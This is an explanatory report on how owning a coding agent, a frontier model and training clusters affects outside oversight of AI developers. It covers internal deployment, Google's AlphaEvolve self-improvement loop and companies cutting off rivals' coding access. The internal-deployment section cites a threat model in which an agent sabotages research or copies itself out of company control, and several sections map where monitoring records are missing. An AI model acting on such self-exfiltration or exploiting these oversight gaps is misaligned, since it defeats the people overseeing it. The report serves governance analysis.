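# Vertical Integration of Coding Agents and Frontier Compute: What It Means for Oversight

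## One company owning the coding agent, the model and the computing power

Vertical integration means that one company controls successive stages of production. In AI software, a vertically integrated company owns a coding agent that professional programmers use, the model behind that agent, and the computing clusters where it trains such models. In late 2026, Google and SpaceX own all three. OpenAI and Anthropic own agents and models but rent most of their computing power. The difference matters for oversight because outsiders learn part of what they know about an AI developer through its suppliers, and a company that supplies itself has fewer of them.

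### Agents, models and clusters

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human input. Given a bug report, it reads the code, edits the files that seem to be at fault, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, divides coding agents into two layers, the harness and the model. The harness is the software that manages planning, tool use, code search and interaction with the programmer, while the model supplies the reasoning. One harness can work with several models. SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The product still supports models from Anthropic, Google and others, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands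 Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available, such as the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. Companies train these models on large groups of linked AI chips, usually GPUs (graphics processors), called training clusters. IDC reports that training successive generations of a model uses thousands of chips for weeks at a time and requires hundreds of megawatts of uninterrupted power, supplied under utility agreements that take years to negotiate. It concludes that access to chips largely determines which companies can compete at the frontier. The same chips can also run models for paying customers or the company's own staff, and their owner can switch them between training and running models without buying anything or telling anyone.

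Much AI research consists of programming, so companies that build coding agents can use them in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). It also describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, and then confirmed a fix. Claude took about two hours to do what Anthropic counts as two to three days of normal work.

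In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on the company's stock-market prospectus, gave 90% in October. Such shares are a poor guide to speed because, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out, nobody knows how to convert them into a speed-up for engineers, and they depend on choices such as whether to count throwaway scripts.

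A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. At its extreme, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point, since people are still much better than Claude at choosing which goals to pursue. Such a loop needs an agent to write the code, a model to drive the agent and a cluster to test the results, all of which an integrated company owns.

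### Ownership and long-term contract

A company can own each layer or contract for it, and the two arrangements may look the same day to day. The difference matters when the parties' interests conflict, because no contract covers every situation, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Economists call this right residual control.

Before SpaceX bought it, Cursor depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which competed with it through Claude Code and Codex. According to IDC's analysis, this gave the two rivals influence over Cursor's costs, the timing of its releases and how quickly its product improved. When the purchase closed in August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". Through a partnership, Cursor had already been training a model with SpaceX on Colossus, the supercomputing cluster of SpaceX's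 AI division, xAI. The purchase made Cursor's access to the cluster secure and removed the need to bargain for it.

Anthropic has gone furthest in securing computing power through contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on the company's prospectus, that it had committed at least $542 billion to future computing power and infrastructure, much of it in deals lasting one to 20 years. A 20-year agreement binds the parties about as tightly as many forms of ownership, but other agreements are much looser. Either side can end Anthropic's leases from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, which can be given no earlier than January 2027, according to the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic is also starting Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data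 centers, and Anthropic leases the computing power from them for $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic would own none of the sites, but it would depend less on landlords who are also its competitors.

The table shows how six companies stand in late 2026.

| Company | Coding agent | Frontier model | Training clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns (Antigravity) | Owns (Gemini) | Owns; also rents capacity to Anthropic |
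| SpaceX, with xAI and Cursor | Owns (Grok Build, formerly Cursor) | Owns (Grok, Composer); also offers rivals' models | Owns (Colossus 1 and 2); also rents capacity to Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Owns (Codex) | Owns (GPT) | Rents; Microsoft is its largest supplier |
| Anthropic | Owns (Claude Code) | Owns (Claude) | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX; has begun to lease dedicated sites |
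| Microsoft | Owns (GitHub Copilot) | Owns some models; also uses those of OpenAI and Anthropic | Owns; also rents capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Meta | Owns tools for its own engineers | Owns (the Llama models) | Owns; also rents |

Most of these companies have more than one role. Google was planning in June 2026 to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but it also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's agreements with Google and the chip company Broadcom for five gigawatts, with Amazon for up to five more, and with SpaceX for GPUs in both Colossus clusters. Microsoft is both OpenAI's main supplier of computing power and one of its shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that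 close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion went to Microsoft. Owning shares in a customer while supplying it on that scale ties two companies more closely than an ordinary supply contract would, but less closely than a merger.

### Use inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition, but counts a system only once it performs tasks and generates value, which excludes tools that engineers are still building.

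Before releasing a model, a company normally trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds filters and usage limits, but its own staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, gives the example of an image generator without refusal training, filters or watermarks, which can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. Permissions are also wider inside the company. Kwon and Casper list access to proprietary code, the right to change experimental code, the power to launch training runs and connections to other AI systems. An employee may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, which a customer usually cannot do. Internal systems also change continuously, without the numbered versions that customers expect, so an assessment may soon be out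 of date.

The users are employees, whom the company knows and can discipline. That is a fair reason to relax some safeguards, but it also means no outside user can notice a fault and complain about it in public.

It is hard to tell how closely practice matches this description. Stix and colleagues call their comparison speculative and wrote in 2025 that they had no public evidence on what permissions companies give to internal systems. Anthropic has since described at least one example in its account of the crashing training jobs, where an agent had access to a live cluster. Stix and colleagues did find evidence on how long companies keep systems internal before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and finished its speech generator Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024.

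METR argues that the period before a model's release matters because a powerful model can harm people who never use it, and can do so before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Thieves may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or an agent may pursue goals that nobody intended and sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. Testing just before release is too late for these risks, whereas crash tests only need to happen before a car is sold because they protect its buyers. The argument applies to Anthropic, which rents its clusters, as much as to Google, which owns them. Internal deployment does not depend on vertical integration, although integration may change who hears about it.

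### Who outside can see in

Integration removes the model supplier and the compute provider as observers. When a company buys access to a model, the seller meters and logs that access, so it can see how many requests arrive, when they arrive and, depending on the contract, what they contain. While Cursor ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, those companies could see part of its traffic. They can't see any traffic that Cursor moves to Grok or Composer, its owner's models. Such a supplier was always rare, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their agents on their own models.

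A compute provider knows how many chips its tenant uses and when. Thousands of chips in heavy use for weeks would suggest a training run. A provider would probably find it much harder to tell whether a finished model was serving customers or the company's own researchers, which is what matters for overseeing internal deployment. Anthropic also uses its own software to spread its work over several providers, so each sees only part of it. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, as Forlini reported, and may use what they learn to compete. That commercial motive gives providers little reason to share what they notice. Outsiders therefore lose some potential information when a developer moves to its own cluster, but less than the provider's access to the hardware might suggest.

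Customers see only what a company releases. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' attention as signals that follow a release. A model that stays inside the company produces none of these, regardless of who owns the chips. Programmers who switch between models in one editor are constantly comparing them, so integration could reduce these signals further if the owner of a popular coding agent shut out other companies' models, which SpaceX has not done.

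Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models and examine safety claims using what the developer agrees to show them. Buying a cluster does not change that agreement. Regulators see mainly what the law requires a company to report, and Kwon and Casper found gaps in how American and European rules treat internal use. A regulator who doubts a developer's account of its training runs could, with the right legal powers, check it against an independent compute provider's records, but if the developer owns the cluster, the account and the records come from the same company.

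Vertical integration can leave investors better or worse informed. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's prospectus, in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, which is useful for any regulator to know. Cursor was a private company and now belongs to a listed one, so its shareholders may learn more than before, or its figures may be reported only as part of a much larger group's. Investors who are also suppliers have two sources of information but not necessarily any say in the company's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are primarily strategic business partners.

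Employees see more of what a company does than anyone else, and integration doesn't change that. METR recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers so that the public can trust companies to follow their own safety policies. A merger does change the position of some staff, such as a data center technician who wants to report a tenant, because the tenant is now their employer rather than a customer.

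### The case for a single owner

Having fewer observers does not necessarily make oversight worse. When separate firms supply the computing power, the model and the agent, each holds only part of the record. The cloud provider knows which chips ran, the model developer knows which model ran on them, and the agent's maker knows what the programmer asked for. If something goes wrong, each can claim confidentiality or blame another. An integrated company holds the whole record, so a regulator could obtain it with one order and would know whom to hold liable. Kwon and Casper draw a comparison with nuclear power, where inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Such a system is surely easier to run when one operator is responsible for the whole plant.

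The weakness of this view is that it assumes a capable inspector exists. A single owner is easier to inspect if an authority has the right to enter and the staff to understand what it finds. Where companies mostly write their own summaries for the regulator, a merger removes separate companies that could observe each other in the course of business, and no official observer replaces them. Whether integration helps or harms oversight therefore depends heavily on the surrounding law.

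### Three questions about integration

The effect of ownership is best judged by comparing an integrated company with one that has the same agent, model and computing power under contract. Anthropic already writes most of its code with its own agent on rented chips, so heavy use of AI in AI research is not by itself an effect of owning clusters.

1. Can an integrated company use a powerful model internally, without outsiders knowing, more widely or for longer than a company that rents? The answer turns on how much suppliers really see and whether they would tell anyone.
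2. Does common ownership speed up the self-improvement loop? It might do so by giving researchers chips without negotiation, or by feeding what programmers do with the agent back into the training of the next model. A good contract might achieve the same.
3. Does integration weaken external audit, meaning an examination of a company's systems or safety claims by people outside it? An auditor needs access, which the company or the law must grant, and also some independent record against which to check what the company provides. Integration threatens the independent record more than the access.

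## Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improved Google's own computing

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It rewrites a program many times, scores each version automatically and builds on the versions that score well. Google applied it to its own operations, including the software that assigns work to machines in its data centers, the code that trains its Gemini models and a circuit in its AI chips. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's changes, so a change that speeds up Gemini's training also helps produce the models that the next AlphaEvolve will use. AlphaEvolve is an early documented example of a self-improvement loop inside a company that designs its own chips, runs its own data centers and trains its own models.

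### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, a white paper on the system, describe a search that starts with a person. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluation function, which takes a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, higher being better. The first program can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps:

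1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material from the user, such as equations or papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of existing code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent to make a child program.
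5. The evaluation function runs the child and scores it.
6. The child enters the database with its score.

The database keeps several populations of programs that develop separately, and it preserves good programs of different kinds. If every round started from the top scorer, the search could get stuck on the first decent idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, gives program length and complexity as examples of the traits the database balances.

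The version in the white paper used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The system runs easy tests first, so bad candidates use little computing. Novikov and colleagues still consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing evaluating one candidate, and a search takes thousands of model responses. A company with spare chips can run such searches at little extra cost.

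The researchers also switched off parts of the system one at a time. On a matrix multiplication problem, results got worse when they used only a small model or when every round started from the same program. AlphaEvolve thus improves as its underlying model does, which is one of the two links a self-improvement loop needs. The other is that AlphaEvolve's results improve the model.

### A small example

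Google's data centers run on Borg, software that decides which machine runs each job. A job needs both processor capacity and memory. When a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is stranded, because no further job can use it. AlphaEvolve found a formula that scores every machine able to run a given job, and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. If the job would take a share *c* of the machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, then

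score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5. Machine B has 2.5 cores and 40 GB free, so *c* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.2.

Suppose also that the parent program contains only the first two terms of the formula. Both machines then score −1, so the program cannot rank one above the other. A model proposes adding the two ratios, which penalise an uneven fit. Machine A now scores −3 and machine B −5.25, so the job goes to A. That leaves A with 2 cores and 8 GB, enough for another job of the same size, whereas B would have had half a core and 32 GB left over. The evaluation function tests the new formula in a simulation of past workloads. If the formula strands less capacity than the parent's did, it enters the database with a higher score, and later rounds can build on it.

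The numbers and the intermediate step are invented, but the final formula is the one Google uses. The real search started from the rule Borg already used.

### What Google gained

Novikov and colleagues report four improvements to Google's computing. The last column of the table adds who could make each kind of change.

| Target | Change | Reported result | Who could do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
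| Data center scheduling | New formula for ranking machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average | The operator of the data center |
| Gemini training | New rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications | That code runs 23% faster on average; training takes 1% less time | Any company that trains models |
| Running a model on GPUs | Edits to compiler-generated code for attention, a core operation in language models | 32% speedup, and 15% for the surrounding code | Any company that runs its own models |
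| Chip design | Removal of unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit | Google built the change into an upcoming chip | The chip's designer |

The scheduling result is the best supported. Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across all its data centers, where measurements matched the simulation. In a fleet of a million identical machines, 0.7% would equal the capacity of 7,000 machines.

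The chip result is the weakest. AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), and Google's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct. However, according to the white paper, design software used later in the process independently found the same simplification, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

AlphaEvolve had more to improve because Google owns every layer of its computing. A company that rents computing power can't rewrite its provider's scheduler or redesign the chips, but it can tune its own training code, which is how AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training. Klarna, a payments company and Google Cloud customer, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the project. The most direct link in the loop, using a coding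 agent to speed up model training, therefore doesn't depend on owning a cluster.

### Why a 1% saving is not runaway growth

A 1% cut in training time shortens a 100-day training run to 99 days. If the run would have used $100 million of computing power, the cut saves $1 million. That saving is worthwhile, but halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% cuts, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5.

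Speeding up the same piece of code can't shorten the run much more, so further gains have to come from other parts of the system. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the code's own running time by about 19%. For that to shorten the whole run by 1%, the code must originally have taken up about 5% of it. Making the code instantaneous would therefore save only about 5% in total.

Runaway growth would require each gain to lead to another at least as large. Suppose a 1% gain leads to a second gain *r* times as large, which leads to a third *r* times as large as the second, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the gains add up to 1%/(1 − *r*), which is 2% if *r* is 0.5. They grow without limit only if *r* is at least 1. Saving 1% on a training run might make Gemini slightly better, and the better Gemini might find slightly better code, so *r* is probably far below 1 for this kind of gain. Novikov and colleagues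 called the gains "moderate" and wrote that each round of improvement took months.

They also propose that Google could take a more direct route and train the next Gemini to find on its own what the current one finds only through AlphaEvolve's long searches. That would improve the model itself as well as make it cheaper to train, and could produce a much larger *r*.

People also limit the speed of the loop, because they have to define each problem and decide how to score it, and faster training doesn't shorten that work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

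### More than a year in use before publication

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the scheduling formula had been in production "for over a year" by the announcement on 14 May 2025, so Google was using it before mid-May 2024. VentureBeat described AlphaEvolve itself as "quietly at work inside Google" for that long, which is slightly imprecise because the formula, once written, runs without AI. Google DeepMind also wrote that it had introduced AlphaEvolve's algorithms across Google's data centers, hardware and software over the previous year.

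Google had published FunSearch, a simpler predecessor of AlphaEvolve, in 2023, so an informed reader might have guessed that the company would try something similar on its own systems, but outsiders had no practical way to find out that it had. Google's cloud customers can't tell which machine a job has gone to, and Google wasn't renting its computers from another company that might have noticed. Such a company would probably have missed the faster training code too, since busy chips look much the same when the code on them is 1% more efficient. For changes like these, a company that owns its cluster can hide little more than one that rents.

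Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* noted that researchers outside the company had no access to AlphaEvolve when it was published. Davis made the same point in an academic review, adding that Google had made FunSearch available to researchers. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests. According to the article, Google had promised such disclosures at an international summit in Seoul a year earlier. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming.

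Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a product that outsiders can try on their own problems. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025, and general availability followed in July 2026.

Google's internal use of AlphaEvolve has also grown. In its May 2026 update, Google DeepMind called it "a core component of our infrastructure" and a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the amount of data that Spanner, Google's database system, writes to storage relative to the original request. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time, the best measure of whether the loop has strengthened.

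### Checking the results

AlphaEvolve depends on automatic scoring, because language models often write plausible code that is wrong, and the evaluation function catches much of it. Scoring also makes individual changes fairly safe to adopt. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found capable of running the job, so a bad formula would waste capacity but would not send a job to a machine that can't run it. The new rule for matrix multiplication changes how the chip divides up the work but not the mathematics. For the attention code, where a mistake could more easily have slipped through, Google compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed the final one.

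Anyone can check some of AlphaEvolve's other results. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. Google published the procedure, so a mathematician can work through it and count the multiplications. Outsiders can't check the 0.7% and 1% figures this way, because they depend on workloads and training runs that only Google can see. It is also hard to tell from outside how much engineering time AlphaEvolve saved on the training code. The white paper gives a figure of several months, while the announcement made the same week gives weeks.

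Each score also covers only one change. A regulator worried about a self-improvement loop would need to know how much all such changes together speed up Google's research, which no evaluation function measures.

### What Google discloses about internal use

Google addresses that question in its safety policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, counts internal use as high-risk if it could enable severe harm, and gives the automation of AI research as an example. It sets two thresholds for such research:

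- **Acceleration:** Google has used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- **Automation:** the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

A 1% cut in training time is far below either threshold. If a model does reach one, Google must review the remaining risk and find it acceptable before any high-risk internal use. The review includes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the danger enough. Google had required such reviews only for external launches until September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced their extension to large-scale internal use.

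The framework requires a full assessment of a new frontier model's capabilities before its first external release, but sets no such deadline for internal use. However, Google runs lighter checks on versions of a model as they finish training, and these may lead to a full assessment.

Google may use its own data on how much AI is speeding up its work to judge whether a model has reached the research thresholds. This is sensible, because the company knows more about its research than any outside test could show, but it also keeps the most important evidence inside the company. Google says it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not mitigated. That commitment does not apply if Google judges that its safeguards are sufficient. A review of the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety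 Framework v3.1*, welcomed its new, lower warning thresholds but found the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, whereas METR has estimated a marked acceleration at Anthropic. The report also found that AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. AlphaEvolve fits that description, since it can speed up one component many times over while barely changing the overall pace of research. The report has separate headings for independent external testing under weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none in its assessment of AI research, although Google did take part in METR's assessment of agents inside four companies. Argon, the model the report covers, is no longer Google's best. On 28 October,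 *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model, built for the kind of long tasks that AI research involves.

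## AI companies cutting off rivals' coding tools, 2025–2026

Google runs AlphaEvolve on its own models, so no outside supplier holds a record of how Google uses it. Other AI developers have at times written their code with a rival's model. Anthropic restricted such access three times between June 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI announced a similar step in August 2026 but has since reversed it. Each time, the customer was a competitor or a company that a competitor had bought or planned to buy. The disputes give some idea of what a supplier can learn about another AI company's internal work and how it uses that knowledge.

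### Windsurf and OpenAI, 2025

Windsurf is an AI code editor that, like Cursor, lets programmers choose among several companies' models. In early June 2025, after news reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of Cognition, which later bought Windsurf. Windsurf had been willing to pay for the capacity, and it could get some from other companies that host Claude, but not enough. It withdrew the models from users on free plans and trials, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

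Those users could still use Claude with their own API keys, which are codes that tie requests to a paying account. A programmer who enters a key in an editor pays the model's developer directly, and the editor only passes the requests along.

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan's explanation for the cut: "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, but the takeover was probably the more important reason. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and by 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

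On 1 August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5, which was "a direct violation of our terms of service". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) also reports OpenAI's reply that it had only been comparing Claude with its own models, as is standard in the industry. Neither company's statement mentions advance notice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and tested it on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

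The companies agreed that OpenAI had used Claude but disagreed about the purpose. Anthropic's logs might settle the question, but outsiders have only the companies' statements.

### xAI, January 2026

In early January 2026, engineers at xAI, which was not yet part of SpaceX, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. Co-founder Tony Wu told them in a memo that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors", VentureBeat reported. Wu assumed many of them had already noticed, which suggests they had no warning. "We will get a hit on productivity," he wrote, but the cut-off "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models". Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* credits the journalist Kylie Robison with obtaining the memo.

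xAI, which makes Claude's direct rival Grok, had therefore been using Claude to write its code. Gergely observed in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that outsiders know about xAI's reliance on Cursor only "because they got cut off".

When Cursor supplies a model itself, the programmer's request goes to Cursor, which adds relevant code and instructions and sends it to the model's developer under Cursor's account. Anthropic would normally see a request from Cursor, not from xAI, so identifying xAI's engineers took some work. Because the block stopped xAI's staff but not Cursor's other customers, either Anthropic or Cursor must have matched requests to an employer. Cursor knows who pays for each account, and VentureBeat's sources said it played a pivotal role in the discovery but did not explain what it did.

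Suppliers can also misidentify users. In the same week, Anthropic blocked programs that posed as Claude Code to use its cheaper subscriptions, and its filters mistakenly banned some accounts.

Wu's remark about productivity is rare direct evidence that a frontier developer expected to work more slowly without a rival's agent. But it includes no figure for the expected slowdown and doesn't show how much of the work on Grok depended on Claude. A programmer who loses a favourite tool may also be slower for a few weeks only because the replacement is unfamiliar.

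xAI did go on to build up its own coding tools. Woo and Wayt, in *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*, reported that Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg would leave Cursor and report directly to Elon Musk, who had said that xAI was "currently behind on coding". SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, bought Cursor itself in August. It would be too much to say that Anthropic's block caused the purchase, but losing a rented agent overnight gives a developer an obvious reason to want its own.

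### Cursor, August 2026

On 28 August, two weeks after that purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shut-off on 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days, the longest notice its contract provided for. Under the contract, OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI would keep existing models available until the shut-off but would not supply new ones, including its forthcoming Astra.

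OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It noted that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), users of the Cursor editor draw a large stream of answers from OpenAI's models on debugging, code review and tool use, the kind of material that would help train a better Grok. IDC knew of no accusation that Cursor itself had misused these answers.

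Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of the editor's traffic. Programmers who wanted them after November could have used their own API keys at standard prices. This would have been less convenient, since Cursor would no longer have handled the billing or chosen among OpenAI's models for them. As IDC notes, each of these customers would have had a direct contract with OpenAI, which might have made it easier for the company to trace a suspicious pattern of requests to its sender.

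The shut-off never took place. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible, but it did not describe the protections. If they include monitoring what SpaceX does with the outputs, OpenAI may now see more of its rival's editor than it did when Cursor was independent.

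### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service" or to train competing models, and from helping anyone else do either. Taken literally, this covers any AI developer that writes its code with Claude, as well as Cursor, whose editor competes with Claude Code, though Anthropic can approve exceptions.

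OpenAI's services agreement is narrower. It bars customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, but not from building a competing code editor. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the business terms of SpaceX's AI subsidiary, forbid training any AI model on its output unless the customer's order allows it. xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* prohibited developing "models or services that compete with xAI", a rule much like the one xAI broke as a customer of OpenAI.

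Anthropic's standard terms also let it suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer, or one of the customer's users, has broken the rule on competing products. It then only has to make reasonable efforts to send written notice, whereas it must give 30 days' notice to end a contract without a particular reason. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, as Cursor did with OpenAI, so the standard terms may not have governed all of these disputes.

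If the ban covers almost any use by a rival, the supplier can tolerate that use for years and then enforce the ban when its interests change. Competition law may limit this discretion.

### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

Anthropic used that discretion in Cursor's favour. A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) points out that Brown gave no reason, and that Anthropic had better grounds for leaving than OpenAI did. Anthropic's terms were broader, it had restricted Windsurf only because a competitor might buy it, and Cursor's new owner included the company whose engineers Anthropic had blocked in January.

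State of AI offers two explanations for why Anthropic didn't drop Cursor. One is revenue, because Claude is the most used family of models in Cursor and brings Anthropic several billion dollars a year there. The other is computing power, because Anthropic has rented chips from SpaceX since May, in a deal it linked to higher usage limits for Claude Code, and dropping Cursor would have meant a dispute with SpaceX. IDC also considers the chips a plausible reason.

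Both explanations are guesses based on the companies' commercial positions, and revenue alone may account for the decisions. OpenAI does not depend on SpaceX in a comparable way, according to State of AI, but it also ended up supplying Cursor. Anthropic also changed course less than it seems. In January it had cut off xAI's engineers but not Cursor's other customers, and in 2025 Kaplan had said that Anthropic did not see Cursor as a competitor.

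If the chips did influence the decision, that is a problem for anyone hoping suppliers will monitor their customers. Anthropic would have to weigh any complaint about SpaceX's use of Claude against the risk to its own supply of computing power.

### Suppliers as outside observers

Which outside companies hold records of a developer's coding work depends on who owns the model and the editor. The table excludes companies that rent chips to the developer.

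| What the developer's engineers use | Outside companies that may hold records |
|---|---|
| A rival's model in an independent editor | The model's supplier and the editor's maker |
| A rival's model in the developer's own editor | The model's supplier |
| The developer's own model in an independent editor | The editor's maker |
| The developer's own model in its own editor | None |

In January 2026, xAI's engineers were working under the arrangement in the first row. Since SpaceX bought Cursor, they can work under the one in the last row. In theory, this change clearly reduces oversight.

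The lost records were of limited use, mainly because they covered xAI's use of Claude and not xAI's own unreleased models. Anthropic could have learned from the requests what code xAI's engineers wanted, and perhaps something about their research plans, but not what an unreleased version of Grok was doing. Suppliers know even less about the leading developers, which mostly use their own models.

The records are also hard to obtain and may not be kept for long. Anthropic's terms treat a customer's requests and Claude's answers as confidential, and Anthropic may disclose them to outsiders such as regulators only if the law or a court requires it. SpaceXSI normally deletes such content within 30 days. Customers can choose a service that deletes it within an hour, and SpaceXSI warns them that it could not produce the deleted content even under a subpoena. A regulator who began an inquiry two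 months after an incident might find that the supplier had already deleted the relevant records.

xAI's use of Claude also became public through a leaked staff memo rather than any disclosure by Anthropic. Employees of an integrated company can leak memos too, but they may have less reason to write one if no supplier can cut them off.

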